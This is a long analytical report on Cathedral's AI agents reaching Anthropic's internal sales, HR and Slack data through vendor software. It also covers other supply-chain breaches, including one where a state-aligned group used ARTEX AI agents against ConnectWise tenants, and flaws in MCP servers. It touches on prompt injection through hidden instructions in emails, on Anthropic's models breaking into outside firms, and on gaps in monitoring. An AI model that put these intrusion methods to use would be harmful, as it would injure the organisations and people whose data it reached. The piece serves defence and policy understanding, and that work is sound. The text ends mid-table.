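Klue, which sells research on competitors to sales teams, detected a break-in on 12 June 2026. Microsoft's evidence suggests that the intruder was already querying customers' Salesforce data the day before. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reports that the security company Huntress, itself a victim, traced the entry to a still-working credential that Klue had created to test an integration and then abandoned. Nudge Security's *Klue breach exposes Salesforce data across the SaaS supply chain* (2026) describes how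 the intruder used it to reach the tokens that Klue held for its customers and took data from dozens of organisations. Extortion demands followed. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* lists HubSpot, another sales database, and Gong, which records and analyses sales calls, among the other systems the intruder reached.

Old credentials of this kind are common. Microsoft writes that companies often create applications for temporary use and rarely remove them, so the permissions remain. It now offers a tool that finds applications unused for 90 days or more. That helps a customer remove its own unused connections, but Klue's customers couldn't have found the abandoned credential, because it was inside Klue.

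### A vendor's service account: ConnectWise

A larger case was reported in October 2026, shortly before the news about Cathedral. ConnectWise makes software that IT firms use to look after other companies' computers, and its cloud backup product has standing access to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, which hold their email and documents. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940, and considers aligned with the Chinese state, took over several identities that ConnectWise's cloud applications use to log in. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) reports that the group then had AI agents carry out much of the attack using ARTEX, an open-source system that guides an AI model through a break-in, from surveying the target to stealing data.

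Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft as saying that ARTEX let the group "reach more than 2,250 tenants", with its agents trying to sign in 2,900 times a minute. The 2,250 figure is much more likely to be the number of tenants where the agents tried to sign in, as in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, than the number they broke into. At 2,900 attempts a minute, the agents could have tried every tenant once in under 50 seconds. Microsoft said that most of the targeting failed, though the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations", according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. The group usually takes email and other cloud data, according to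 IntelFusions.

In several attacks, Storm-0940 took less than three hours to get from first targeting an organisation to privileged access. This seems much faster than Cathedral's 12 hours, but the two figures are hard to compare because Storm-0940 nearly had access already when it used a ConnectWise identity, while Cathedral's agents apparently had to find a flaw first. The agents' advantage here may have been scale more than skill. Microsoft stressed that agents can work at night, on weekends and on holidays, and can try several routes at once, according to *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026).

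### When the vendor already holds the data: Mixpanel and Fireworks AI

An attacker can steal a customer's data without a token if the vendor already has a copy. OpenAI used an analytics company, Mixpanel, to measure how people used its website for developers. In November 2025 an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a set of customer data. The attack began with a fraudulent text message, so it may not have involved a software flaw. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that Mixpanel claims more than 11,000 corporate customers, which is a count of all the companies that use it, not of those that lost data.

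Mixpanel noticed the attack on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The data could include users' names, email addresses, rough locations, browsers and operating systems, the websites they had come from, and account identifiers. OpenAI said the attacker had not obtained chats, passwords, API keys or payment details, but warned that the exposed data could help someone write convincing scam messages. It stopped using Mixpanel, and in December clarified that the incident had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, whom it had already notified.

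OpenAI wrote that "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems", which was accurate, although people's details had still leaked. The theft took place on Mixpanel's computers, so OpenAI's own logs would probably have contained nothing unusual. A customer in this position has to rely on the vendor to notice the theft and work out what was taken.

A customer's data may also be held by a company the customer has never dealt with. In November 2026 Notion, which makes an app for notes and shared documents, warned customers about a break-in at one of its suppliers, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular customer. A company could have reviewed Notion's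 security carefully without asking about Fireworks.

### AI assistants connected to company data

AI assistants are a newer kind of integration. An assistant is more useful at work if it can search the company's files or update its sales records, but until recently developers often had to write separate code for each connection. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections, and in December 2025 it gave the standard to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. To use MCP, a company or an individual developer runs a program called an MCP server, which gives the assistant a list of actions it can take in another product. The server often holds a token or another credential for that product, so the credential's permissions matter, as in the meeting-notes example. An assistant connected to ten products may be able to read data in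 all of them.

*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in MCP software and shared its findings with Newsweek in November 2026. The title is a little misleading, because the flaws were in software that other developers had built around MCP. Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, said the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP, not from the protocol itself. The researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems, and no public information connects MCP to the route that Cathedral's agents took.

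The most serious example in the article may be a flaw in an MCP server from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider. In a test account, the researchers bypassed some of its authentication checks and carried out operations they had no permission for. AWS confirmed the flaw on 27 October and recommended that users upgrade. The researchers also found three flaws in a tool that connects assistants to code repositories. Depending on how a company had set the tool up, the flaws could have exposed its confidential code and login credentials. A flaw in the open-source AI platform Ruflo could have exposed private networks under certain settings. These were demonstrations, and the article doesn't report that anyone had exploited the flaws against a real company.

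MCP servers can be harder to track than integrations that an administrator approves centrally. Hen said that developers and ordinary employees install and use them every day, so a security team may not have a full list. If someone misuses a server that runs under an employee's account, the company's logs may show only that the employee's account read some files. What an assistant fetches also depends partly on the text it reads, so an outsider may be able to misdirect it by hiding instructions in an email or a document.

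After first researching by hand, Alt Security used an AI tool to speed up the search for flaws. Yuval Elbar, one of the researchers, said this took three days. Developers had fixed the five flaws the firm had made public, but by late November they had not yet fixed many of the dozens it had reported privately.

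## What did the agents reach, and how serious was it?

The agents reached business data about Anthropic's staff, customers and partners. According to Cathedral, they also reached Slack messages about advanced AI models. The argument that this was a national security matter depends mostly on those messages, whose content isn't public. There is no sign that the agents reached Claude users' conversations or the model weights.

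### The two lists

Cathedral lists kinds of data, while Anthropic confirms access to a limited set of its sales, HR and IT systems and names only two kinds of data in them. The table combines reports from Yildirim, Chowdhary and 凤凰网.

| Data | Did the agents reach it, according to Cathedral's draft? | Did they reach it, according to Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | Yes | No reported answer |
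| Salaries and job offers | Yes | Confirms access to some HR systems, with no reported answer on this data |
| Slack messages, including discussion of advanced models | Yes | No reported answer |
| Business contacts at customers and partners | No reported claim | Yes, some |
| Basic user account records | No reported claim | Yes, some |
| Claude users' conversations | No reported claim | No |
| Claude's replies | No reported claim | No |
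| Source code | No reported claim | No |
| Model weights | No reported claim | No |

The lists are compatible but overlap very little. Anthropic is not reported to have confirmed or denied that the agents read Slack messages about its models. It may count Slack among its IT systems, in which case it has indirectly confirmed part of Cathedral's claim.

Reports differ on how much code Anthropic's denial covers. Yildirim and Chowdhary report that the company ruled out access to source code, while 凤凰网 reports that it ruled out access to the code of its AI systems. The second, narrower denial would not cover the code of Anthropic's internal tools. Engineers also paste code into chat, so an intruder can see some of it without opening the company's code repositories.

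"Basic user account records" is vague too. It could mean Claude users' accounts or employees' accounts in a business tool. Someone with a Claude account can't tell from the public statements whether their name or email address was among the data.

Neither company has said how much data Cathedral took. Cathedral says it accessed as little as possible, and a tester may need to open only one salary record to show that an intruder could read the rest. A thief would probably have copied everything. Cathedral's list is therefore a better guide to what a hostile intruder could have taken than to how much Cathedral took.

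No outside party is known to have confirmed either list.

### The national security argument

Cathedral described in its draft a serious gap between new attack capabilities and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology, according to 凤凰网. The unnamed senior administration official said Anthropic controls something close to nuclear weapons material. Tangermann quotes the official as saying that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. Yildirim writes that officials fear Chinese hackers who obtained Anthropic's trade secrets could replicate its models and perhaps surpass them.

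Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Flaws in ordinary business software gave the agents access to internal discussion of advanced models.
2. A new start-up did this quickly.
3. A foreign state could do the same.
4. Such discussion would help a rival build competing models.

Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the national security implications. The coverage doesn't include Anthropic's detailed reasoning, but the main reason is presumably that the agents didn't reach the weights or the code. Anthropic did inform federal officials about the incident.

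**Ordinary software led to discussion of advanced models.** Anthropic's confirmation supports the part about ordinary software, but the part about advanced models rests on Cathedral's draft. Even if the draft is accurate, "discussing advanced models" could describe a message about how researchers fixed a training problem, or one from a salesperson asking when a customer can try the next Claude. The systems that Anthropic confirmed belong to sales, HR and IT, which makes messages like the salesperson's somewhat more likely. But an integration with broad permissions can often read channels across a company, including those that researchers use.

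A little evidence suggests that important conversations at Anthropic happen in Slack. 凤凰网 reports that an employee who resigned publicly in September 2026 criticised the company for relying on conventional commercial software and argued that technology of this kind should not be launched from a private company's Slack group. But this complaint was about how Anthropic is run, and it doesn't show what researchers write in Slack.

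Cathedral's wording may also make the finding sound larger than it was. The company wrote that weaknesses in common software can "compromise the infrastructure of even the most advanced organizations". Many readers will take an AI company's "infrastructure" to mean the computers that train and run its models, but neither company is reported to have said that the agents got into those computers.

**A new start-up did it quickly.** The founders, whom the official called kids, had $160 million, and one of them had been the Pentagon's chief data officer. The 12-hour figure doesn't include the days of failed attempts that Anthropic describes. Still, the speed is believable. A US official told the Associated Press (in a story carried by the broadcaster KIRO 7) that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test with US intelligence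 agencies. That official cautioned that this didn't mean Mythos could exploit them in that time.

If a leading model can find flaws that fast in some of the government's most secure systems, a quick break-in is only weak evidence that Anthropic's defences were unusually poor. It is better evidence that companies in general now have less time to find and fix their flaws. That wider problem may worry the government more than one careless AI company would.

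**A foreign state could do the same.** This is the best-supported premise. In a letter to the US national cyber director, Senators Hassan and Ernst cite Anthropic's finding that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in September 2025 to attack 30 organisations, including government agencies in several countries. In the ConnectWise attacks, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state combined AI agents with access through a vendor. The official's suggestion that the Chinese "aren't far behind" seems too mild, since hackers working for or alongside the Chinese state already use similar methods.

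It is less clear whether such a group could have stayed inside Anthropic's systems for long. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity, but spies might have moved more slowly and hidden more carefully than testers who planned to report what they found.

**The discussion would help a rival.** Whether this is true depends on what the messages contained and who read them. The comparison with nuclear material is also most misleading here. If anything at Anthropic resembles such material, it is the models, which the agents are not known to have reached. They reached something more like the staff records and internal mail of a weapons laboratory. A foreign intelligence service would very much want those, but it couldn't build a weapon from them alone.

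### What the data is worth without the weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI developers can protect what they know, as opposed to the models they have already built. The researchers work at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, and their report extends its earlier framework for protecting model weights. They define algorithmic insights as the new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a way to clean training data, a change to a model's design, or a method for running a finished model at lower cost.

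Stolen know-how takes more work to use than stolen weights, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, so the RAND researchers consider some insights strategically more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. A rival that had learned the method before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but could have made each of its later models much more useful.

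Better techniques also save computing power. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using techniques two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power as a competitor using current ones. A country that can't get enough advanced chips could therefore gain a lot from a competitor's methods, though one leaked message would contain only a small part of two years' progress.

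Know-how is hard to protect because much of it can be stated briefly and it exists in many places. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can convey some of them. Participants in their expert workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An idea like that could leak just as easily through a Slack message.

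There are three main limits on what a thief could do with it:

- **Age.** Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them or something better replaces them. Others last for years. Outsiders can also guess some ideas from a released product, so messages about unreleased models are likely to be the most valuable.
- **Resources.** A training method is of little direct use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, although they could sell it to someone who has them.
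- **Completeness.** A complex training system can take tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can reconstruct from a few chat messages.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows both the value of good methods and the need for resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, at least partly because of better algorithms. But the widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run, and analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Someone who stole Anthropic's Slack messages but had no data centre would still be far from building a competitor to Claude.

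The RAND researchers' work makes it plausible that internal messages could help a rival. But it can't show that the messages Cathedral found would have done so, because the researchers don't try to measure the damage from any particular theft.

The other data could help a spy target employees. Experts the RAND team consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from the least capable to the most capable states, and staff records would make it easier. Salary data could help a spy pick out employees who might be open to a bribe, and details of a real job offer could make a fake recruiter's message much more convincing. A competitor could use the same details to outbid Anthropic for researchers.

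Meeting transcripts give an intruder roughly what a hidden microphone would. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an engineer accused of planting a recording device in a conference room that OpenAI's executives used. According to Yildirim, the FBI is exploring whether the engineer, a Saudi national, was trying to steal information for the Saudi government. The accusations are unproven, but if they are true, the engineer took a serious personal risk to get the kind of information that Cathedral says its agents could read remotely.

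Internal messages can also help an intruder get further, because employees sometimes paste passwords and keys into chat, and an intruder can search for them, as in the Salesloft thefts. Neither company is reported to have said that Cathedral's agents found any. But Cathedral was running a test and had reasons to stop, while a hostile intruder would have kept looking for a way to the code or the weights. Cathedral's failure to reach the weights doesn't show that nobody could have reached them from the same starting point, which would depend on how well Anthropic separates its business systems from its research systems.

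### What each side had to gain

Cathedral wants more government contracts, so it had a commercial reason to make the findings sound alarming. Constantin reports that Cathedral hopes to work against China, among other adversaries, and a report that makes officials worry about Chinese hackers and AI agents is good advertising for that work.

Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to play the incidents down because it was about to go public. Associated Press' *Anthropic Files for Potentially the Biggest IPO Ever* (2026) appeared on 26 October, the same day as the Post's article, and Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors deciding whether to buy would have cared a great deal about whether the company could protect its models. Nothing in the coverage suggests that anyone timed the story to coincide with the filing.

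The listing also gave Anthropic a reason to be careful, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important. That risk applies mainly to factual claims. If Anthropic's logs showed that the agents had opened source code or copied weights, its denial could be very costly. Its claim that Cathedral overstated the implications carries much less risk, because it is an opinion and hard to disprove.

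The same distinction applies to Cathedral's account. Inventing a claim about meeting transcripts or salaries would have been risky because Anthropic could use its logs to disprove it. Cathedral took no such risk in calling the findings a "wake-up call for every company in America." The business contacts and account records are probably the most reliable items in the table, because Anthropic admitted to them against its own interest.

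Anthropic's own warnings are a reason to judge its security strictly. According to the Associated Press, its chief executive was warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence as the company filed for its listing. A company that believes this about its technology has more to protect than an ordinary software firm, and the government has a legitimate interest in whether its security works, even if Cathedral exaggerated this case.

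### Did Anthropic notify the people affected?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public breach notice from Anthropic to the employees, job candidates or business contacts whose data the agents could read. Anthropic may have told them privately, as companies often do with their own staff.

The absence of a public notice doesn't mean Anthropic broke the law. American states generally require companies to notify people only when an intruder obtains certain kinds of personal data, such as a name together with a Social Security number or bank account details. A salary figure or a business email address usually isn't enough. HR systems often hold the more sensitive kinds too, but neither company is reported to have said the agents reached that data. European rules cover personal data more broadly, but require a company to tell the people affected only when the risk to them is high.

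OpenAI was more open after the Mixpanel theft. It published an account of the incident and warned users about scam messages. The risk was higher in that case because a criminal had the data. The risk to people in Anthropic's records depends partly on whether Cathedral kept copies of what its agents read, and neither company is reported to have said.

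## Which security weaknesses did the test expose?

Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has published a list of the weaknesses that the agents exploited. Press accounts of Cathedral's draft report give only its broad conclusions about weak business software and lagging defences, not the number or type of flaws or how severe Cathedral considered them.

One test can't show that defences in general lag behind, but Anthropic had given a similar warning in April. In *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), a set of recommendations for other organisations, it said that AI was quickly reducing the time, skill and resources an attacker needs to find and exploit flaws. The two companies seem to agree about the trend but disagree about how badly this case reflects on Anthropic.

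Alex Stamos, the security chief at Cognition who reviewed the draft for the Post, called the risk of connecting third-party applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone, Europa Press reports. According to 凤凰网, he also thought the findings revealed lapses in how Anthropic managed its outside vendors, and that the company could have done better even though the problem is hard. Tangermann extends the criticism to AI developers in general, without naming Stamos.

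Stamos has no obvious reason to favour Cathedral. He used to run security at Facebook, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that he criticised the Trump administration's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026. However, Cognition competes with Anthropic in AI coding tools. His opinion matters mainly because he had read the draft, so he probably knew more about the agents' route than anyone else outside the two companies who has commented by name.

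### Three possible failures

The vendors' code may have had flaws, Anthropic may have given their products more access than they needed, or its monitoring may have detected the intrusion too late. More than one of these may be true.

The evidence is strongest for flawed code, because Anthropic waited for the vendors to confirm repairs before it turned the software back on. How much blame the vendors deserve depends on the kind of flaw. If fixes already existed, as in the OpenAI hack, the vendors were slow to install them. If Cathedral's agents found flaws that nobody knew about, even a careful vendor could have had the same problem.

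It is less clear whether Anthropic gave its software too much access. If the agents broke into a separate product for each kind of data, every product may have had only the access it needed, because an HR product has to read salaries and a meeting recorder has to store transcripts. If they got everything through one connected product, its access was probably too broad, unless it was a search tool or an AI assistant, which may need to read many kinds of data.

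Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* describes the agents searching for paths through applications connected to Anthropic's internal systems, and notes that an attacker with AI agents still needs exploitable flaws and access rights. This suggests that the connections between products mattered, but the article relies on the Post's account of the draft. Stamos's criticism is better evidence that Anthropic itself made mistakes, though "managing vendors" could refer to how the company chose them, how it checked their security, or how much it let their products read.

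The evidence on detection is mixed. Anthropic says it had some early warning, but Cathedral still had time to find the data it described. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026) reports that Anthropic also failed to notice its own models' break-ins at three outside companies when they happened. This is only weak evidence of how well Anthropic would spot an intruder, because monitoring its own experiments is different from monitoring business software.

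### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it. It says it cut off the access the same day, closed the path the agents had used, and kept the software off until the vendors confirmed a fix. It also says it told federal officials and found no sign of other intruders. If this is accurate, it was a good response, but "some" doesn't specify how much of the activity the monitoring missed.

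According to Anthropic, Cathedral's activity included several days of failed attacks on Anthropic's own software. These were probably the easiest part to notice, because failed attacks tend to cause errors and Anthropic's servers would have recorded them. If the monitoring flagged only these attacks, Anthropic may have learned from Cathedral about the route through its vendors.

| If the monitoring flagged | then on the route through the vendors, Anthropic |
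|---|---|
| only the failed attempts on its own software | may have noticed nothing until Cathedral's report |
| the entry, before the agents read any data | noticed early enough to prevent a theft, if someone acted at once |
| the reading of data, while it was happening | noticed early enough to limit a theft |
| traces that staff understood only later | had the evidence but no working alarm |

An alert also doesn't show that anyone responded. Monitoring at a large company produces many alerts, most of them harmless, and a company with a bug bounty should expect outsiders to probe its systems constantly. An analyst could have seen the alert, assumed it was ordinary testing and moved on. Anthropic could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing when the agents got in, when the first alert about the vendors' software appeared, and when the access ended.

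Records can support the statement that nobody else exploited the flaws only for the period they cover. If a flaw existed for a year and the vendor keeps logs for 90 days, the logs cover only about a quarter of the time in which someone could have used it. Anthropic is not reported to have said how long the flaws existed or which records it checked.

The vendors' repairs may also have left the underlying access unchanged. If Anthropic turned the software back on with the same permissions, the next flaw could expose the same data. Closing the exposed path might mean that Anthropic narrowed those permissions, or only that the known way in no longer works. The published account doesn't mention any independent test of the repairs. Anthropic could have asked Cathedral to repeat the attack with the vendors' permission, though the dispute between the two companies may have made that awkward.

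### What Anthropic requires of its vendors

Anthropic publishes a summary of its security commitments, last updated in July 2026. Its vendors must follow a code of conduct that covers data protection and privacy, among other subjects, and apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. Vendors that store, process or host Anthropic's data must also maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications.

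These terms are sensible, but they wouldn't reliably prevent this kind of intrusion. An auditor mostly checks whether a vendor has good security procedures and follows them. Good procedures make flaws less likely, but a programmer can still introduce one after the vendor passes an audit.

The terms also cover the vendors' own security, not how much access Anthropic gives them. The summary doesn't mention limits on what each vendor's product can read, expiry times for tokens, or a requirement that vendors give Anthropic logs. Anthropic may well have internal rules on all of these. It offers its own business customers audit logs and role-based permissions, so it clearly knows why a customer would want them.

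Anthropic has made more detailed public promises about protecting model weights. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, quotes an earlier version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. One security standard in that version aimed to protect the weights from most attackers, including criminal hackers, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees.

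Protecting the weights first makes sense because a thief with enough computing power can use them right away. But this priority may leave internal messages about unreleased models in ordinary business software, even though those messages can contain valuable know-how.

### How a customer can limit the damage

A customer can't fix a vendor's code, but it can limit what an intruder gains from a flaw. This matters more as agents get faster at finding flaws, because a company with 200 outside products can't count on all of them being secure. Outsiders don't know which controls for this Anthropic already had.

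One control is an inventory of integrations, which lists every outside product, what it connects to, what each of its tokens can read, and who in the company is responsible for it. The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which many companies use as a checklist, recommends keeping inventories of the services that suppliers provide. After the Drift thefts, a company without an inventory had to search through its products' settings to find which tokens to cancel, while the thieves might still have been reading its data.

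Keeping the inventory is tedious. If a company has 200 products with three connections each, and checking a connection takes 15 minutes, one review takes 150 hours, or almost four working weeks for one person. The list goes out of date as soon as an employee connects a new tool. It also can't include anything the company can't see, such as the abandoned credential inside Klue. An inventory doesn't stop an intruder unless someone uses it to remove connections or permissions.

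Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. A website chatbot like Drift, for example, arguably doesn't need to read all of a company's support cases. NIST's framework includes least privilege, and in 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the OAuth standard, recommended limiting each token's permissions to the minimum its use requires. If Cathedral's agents did move from one product into others, least privilege would probably have helped more than any other control, because it works even when nobody knows about the flaw.

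Least privilege requires someone to find out what each product needs. If they remove too many permissions, the product stops working and employees ask for the old permissions back. Least privilege also does little for products that need a lot of data. A payroll product must read salaries, and a company-wide search tool must read nearly everything. The search tool can show each employee only the documents they may open, which limits the damage from one stolen account. But it usually builds an index of all the documents in advance, so an intruder on the vendor's servers may still be able to read them all.

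Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen one, according to the IETF's guidance, which also recommends binding tokens to the program that received them so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere. At Cloudflare, the intruder explored for days before copying anything, so a token that expired after an hour and couldn't be renewed would have interrupted the preparation. But an agent that explores quickly might also finish copying within the hour.

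Integrations that run all day need some way to renew their tokens, and an intruder who controls the vendor's server can use it too. Okta dealt with the stolen Drift tokens differently, by accepting them only from approved internet addresses. This blocked thieves who connected from elsewhere, but it would not have stopped one working from the vendor's own servers. All these measures work only if both products support them, and they can break the integration. If a renewal fails at night, the integration stops until someone notices, and if the vendor moves to new servers, the customer has to update its list of addresses.

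Logs of what vendors' products read can help a customer notice an intrusion that it couldn't prevent, and NIST's framework recommends monitoring the activity of outside service providers. In 2023, hackers linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for more than 20 organisations, including the US State Department. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 review, the department noticed because it had paid for a more detailed log, which recorded when someone accessed messages, and had set up an alert that used it. Microsoft later gave more customers such logs at no extra charge, but many vendors still reserve detailed logs for their most expensive plans.

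Logs are of limited use if nobody reads them in time, as happened at Cloudflare. Software can copy data so quickly that the response probably has to be automatic. For example, a company could cut off any integration that reads ten times its usual daily amount. That rule would stop a bulk copy, but it would also block a legitimate year-end export and miss an intruder who reads only 50 well-chosen messages.

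### Should researchers discuss models in Slack?

A company can also keep its most sensitive discussions out of general-purpose tools, which most employees use and many other products connect to. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems the year before and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Cathedral describes a similar result at Anthropic.

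According to 凤凰网, the employee who criticised Anthropic's reliance on commercial software when he resigned in September 2026 was the researcher Jacob Coxon. Software seems to have been a small part of his complaint. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) and *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) focus on his warning that AI developers are racing towards superintelligence, and neither mentions Slack. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had spent only four months at Anthropic and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

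Anthropic does not appear to have answered the point about commercial software. Huamani reports that it did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the resignation. Nolan reports that two of its employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, responded publicly by agreeing that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon would have known which tools his colleagues used, but his reported remarks don't describe a particular flaw or setting, so they do little to show what Cathedral's agents exploited.

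Replacing Slack with Anthropic's own software wouldn't necessarily be safer. A large vendor has a dedicated security team and many customers who report problems, while an in-house chat program might have flaws that nobody looks for. But outsiders would know less about the in-house program, and fewer products would connect to it. Anthropic says its own software withstood several days of Cathedral's attempts to break in, which suggests it can build software that is hard to breach. Anthropic would also have to maintain the chat program for years, with engineers who could otherwise work on Claude or its security.

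Another option is end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants' devices read the messages. In December 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised senior officials and other likely targets of foreign spies to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging on their phones. The advice wasn't about company chat, but using this encryption there would stop an intruder at a vendor from reading the messages. It would also stop company-wide search tools and AI assistants from reading them, and could make it harder for a company to keep legally required records. An intruder who takes over a researcher's laptop could still read everything on it.

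A cheaper compromise would be to keep Slack but give researchers a separate workspace with no integrations. Someone who stole a token from a sales tool would then learn nothing from it about unreleased models. A flaw in Slack itself could still expose the messages, and researchers would lose some convenient tools. They might also return to the main workspace for quick answers from other teams, so the company would need to check periodically where sensitive conversations are happening.

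## Did the test stay within the bug bounty's rules?

Outsiders can't tell whether Cathedral followed the rules, because neither company has published a record of what the agents did. Anthropic's rules are strict enough to make its accusation plausible. But following those rules would not have made the whole test authorised, because the agents went through other companies' products, which Anthropic can't give permission to test.

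### What the companies disagree about

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not disclosing all its activity, while Cathedral claims it kept data access to a minimum. Both could be true, because Cathedral could have read very little data and still left something out of its report.

Press accounts differ on how broad the accusation is. Yildirim presents the incomplete disclosure as the violation. 凤凰网 lists two complaints, that Cathedral didn't fully follow the rules and that it didn't truthfully disclose everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. The first could refer to a separate violation that nobody has described. Chowdhary writes that Cathedral did not disclose all of its testing, which could mean it left out as little as a few failed attempts. No outlet reports what Anthropic thinks Cathedral left out.

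### Which rules applied?

Anthropic had two sets of public rules for outside researchers in 2026. The older one, the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), covers internet-facing systems that Anthropic owns, operates or controls. It excludes anything a third party owns, operates or controls, "even where under an Anthropic domain", and refers researchers to that party's disclosure programme.

The newer rules are on HackerOne, a platform where companies run bug bounties. Anthropic had an unpaid disclosure programme there, with the same exclusion, but closed it on 7 May and sent researchers to its bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026). This may be why some outlets call the programme a bug bounty and others a disclosure programme.

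The bug bounty rules that Anthropic posted on 7 May are the most likely to have applied in October, unless it revised them in between. Its older Responsible Disclosure Policy probably applied too. In June, the file on Anthropic's website that tells researchers where to report flaws listed a HackerOne form, but Anthropic still named the older policy there as the governing one. In early December, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still placed outsiders' reports under that policy.

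The two texts have nearly the same rules of conduct, but the bug bounty text doesn't contain the third-party exclusion. The omission doesn't mean that researchers were allowed to test vendors' products, because the rules refer to a separate list of covered assets and describe the permitted research as testing "Anthropic's systems". They also offer a discretionary $100 for flaws that third parties fix with Anthropic's coordination, so Anthropic evidently expected some reports about other companies' software. But agreeing to pay for a report is different from permitting the test that produced it. Some companies are clearer, such as the delivery company DoorDash, which excludes third-party services even if they connect to its own systems.

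No outlet reports that Anthropic complained about the choice of target, which would have been an easy violation to point to if the vendors' products were off limits. Anthropic's list of assets may have included those products, or Anthropic may have complained and the coverage left that out.

### What the rules required

The table compares the most relevant bug bounty rules with what the public knows about the test.

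| Rule | What is public |
|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove it exists | Cathedral says it kept data access to a minimum, but no outlet reports how many records its agents opened |
| Don't access the content of communications or other data, except inadvertently | Cathedral's draft describes meeting transcripts and Slack messages |
| Don't download or keep data | Nothing |
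| Report any data accessed inadvertently | Anthropic says Cathedral's disclosure was incomplete |
| Don't tell third parties or the public about a flaw before Anthropic confirms in writing | The draft reached government officials and the Post; no outlet reports whether Anthropic had agreed |
| Label test traffic with a HackerOne username | Nothing |

Cathedral's defence may not be enough even if it is true. Its draft describes Slack messages that discuss advanced models, so a person or an agent presumably read at least some of them. Under the bounty's rules, researchers may exploit a flaw as far as "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists, but under the same rule they are asked to avoid accessing the data it exposes. Cathedral could reply that reading the messages was the only convincing proof. However, a list of channel names or a count of salary records would often prove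 the flaw without opening a message or a record.

Anthropic's accusation is also weak in one respect, because its rules don't explicitly require a log of everything the researcher tried. They require a detailed report with steps that Anthropic can reproduce and an account of any data the researcher accessed by accident. If Cathedral left out a dead end, it is hard to say which rule it broke, but leaving out data that its agents had opened would be a much clearer violation.

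The confidentiality rule may be a bigger problem for Cathedral. Cathedral probably broke this rule if it shared its draft with officials or the Post without Anthropic's written confirmation, but someone else may have passed the draft on. Cathedral's notice to the vendors is easier to defend, because Anthropic says researchers are free to report similar flaws in other organisations' services.

Researchers have to add their HackerOne username to each web request they send. If Cathedral did this, its requests to Anthropic's own servers carried its name and were much easier to notice than a real intruder's, which makes Anthropic's early warning less impressive. If Cathedral left its username out, it broke another rule.

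### Who could authorise the test?

Anthropic can permit people to test its own systems, but testing a vendor's systems requires the vendor's permission. GitHub, for example, states in its own bug bounty terms that it can't authorise research "in the name of other entities", and that a third party may still sue a researcher or call the police. It advises researchers to contact the third party before they start.

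Cathedral's test had at least three steps, which needed different permissions:

| Step | Who could permit it |
|---|---|
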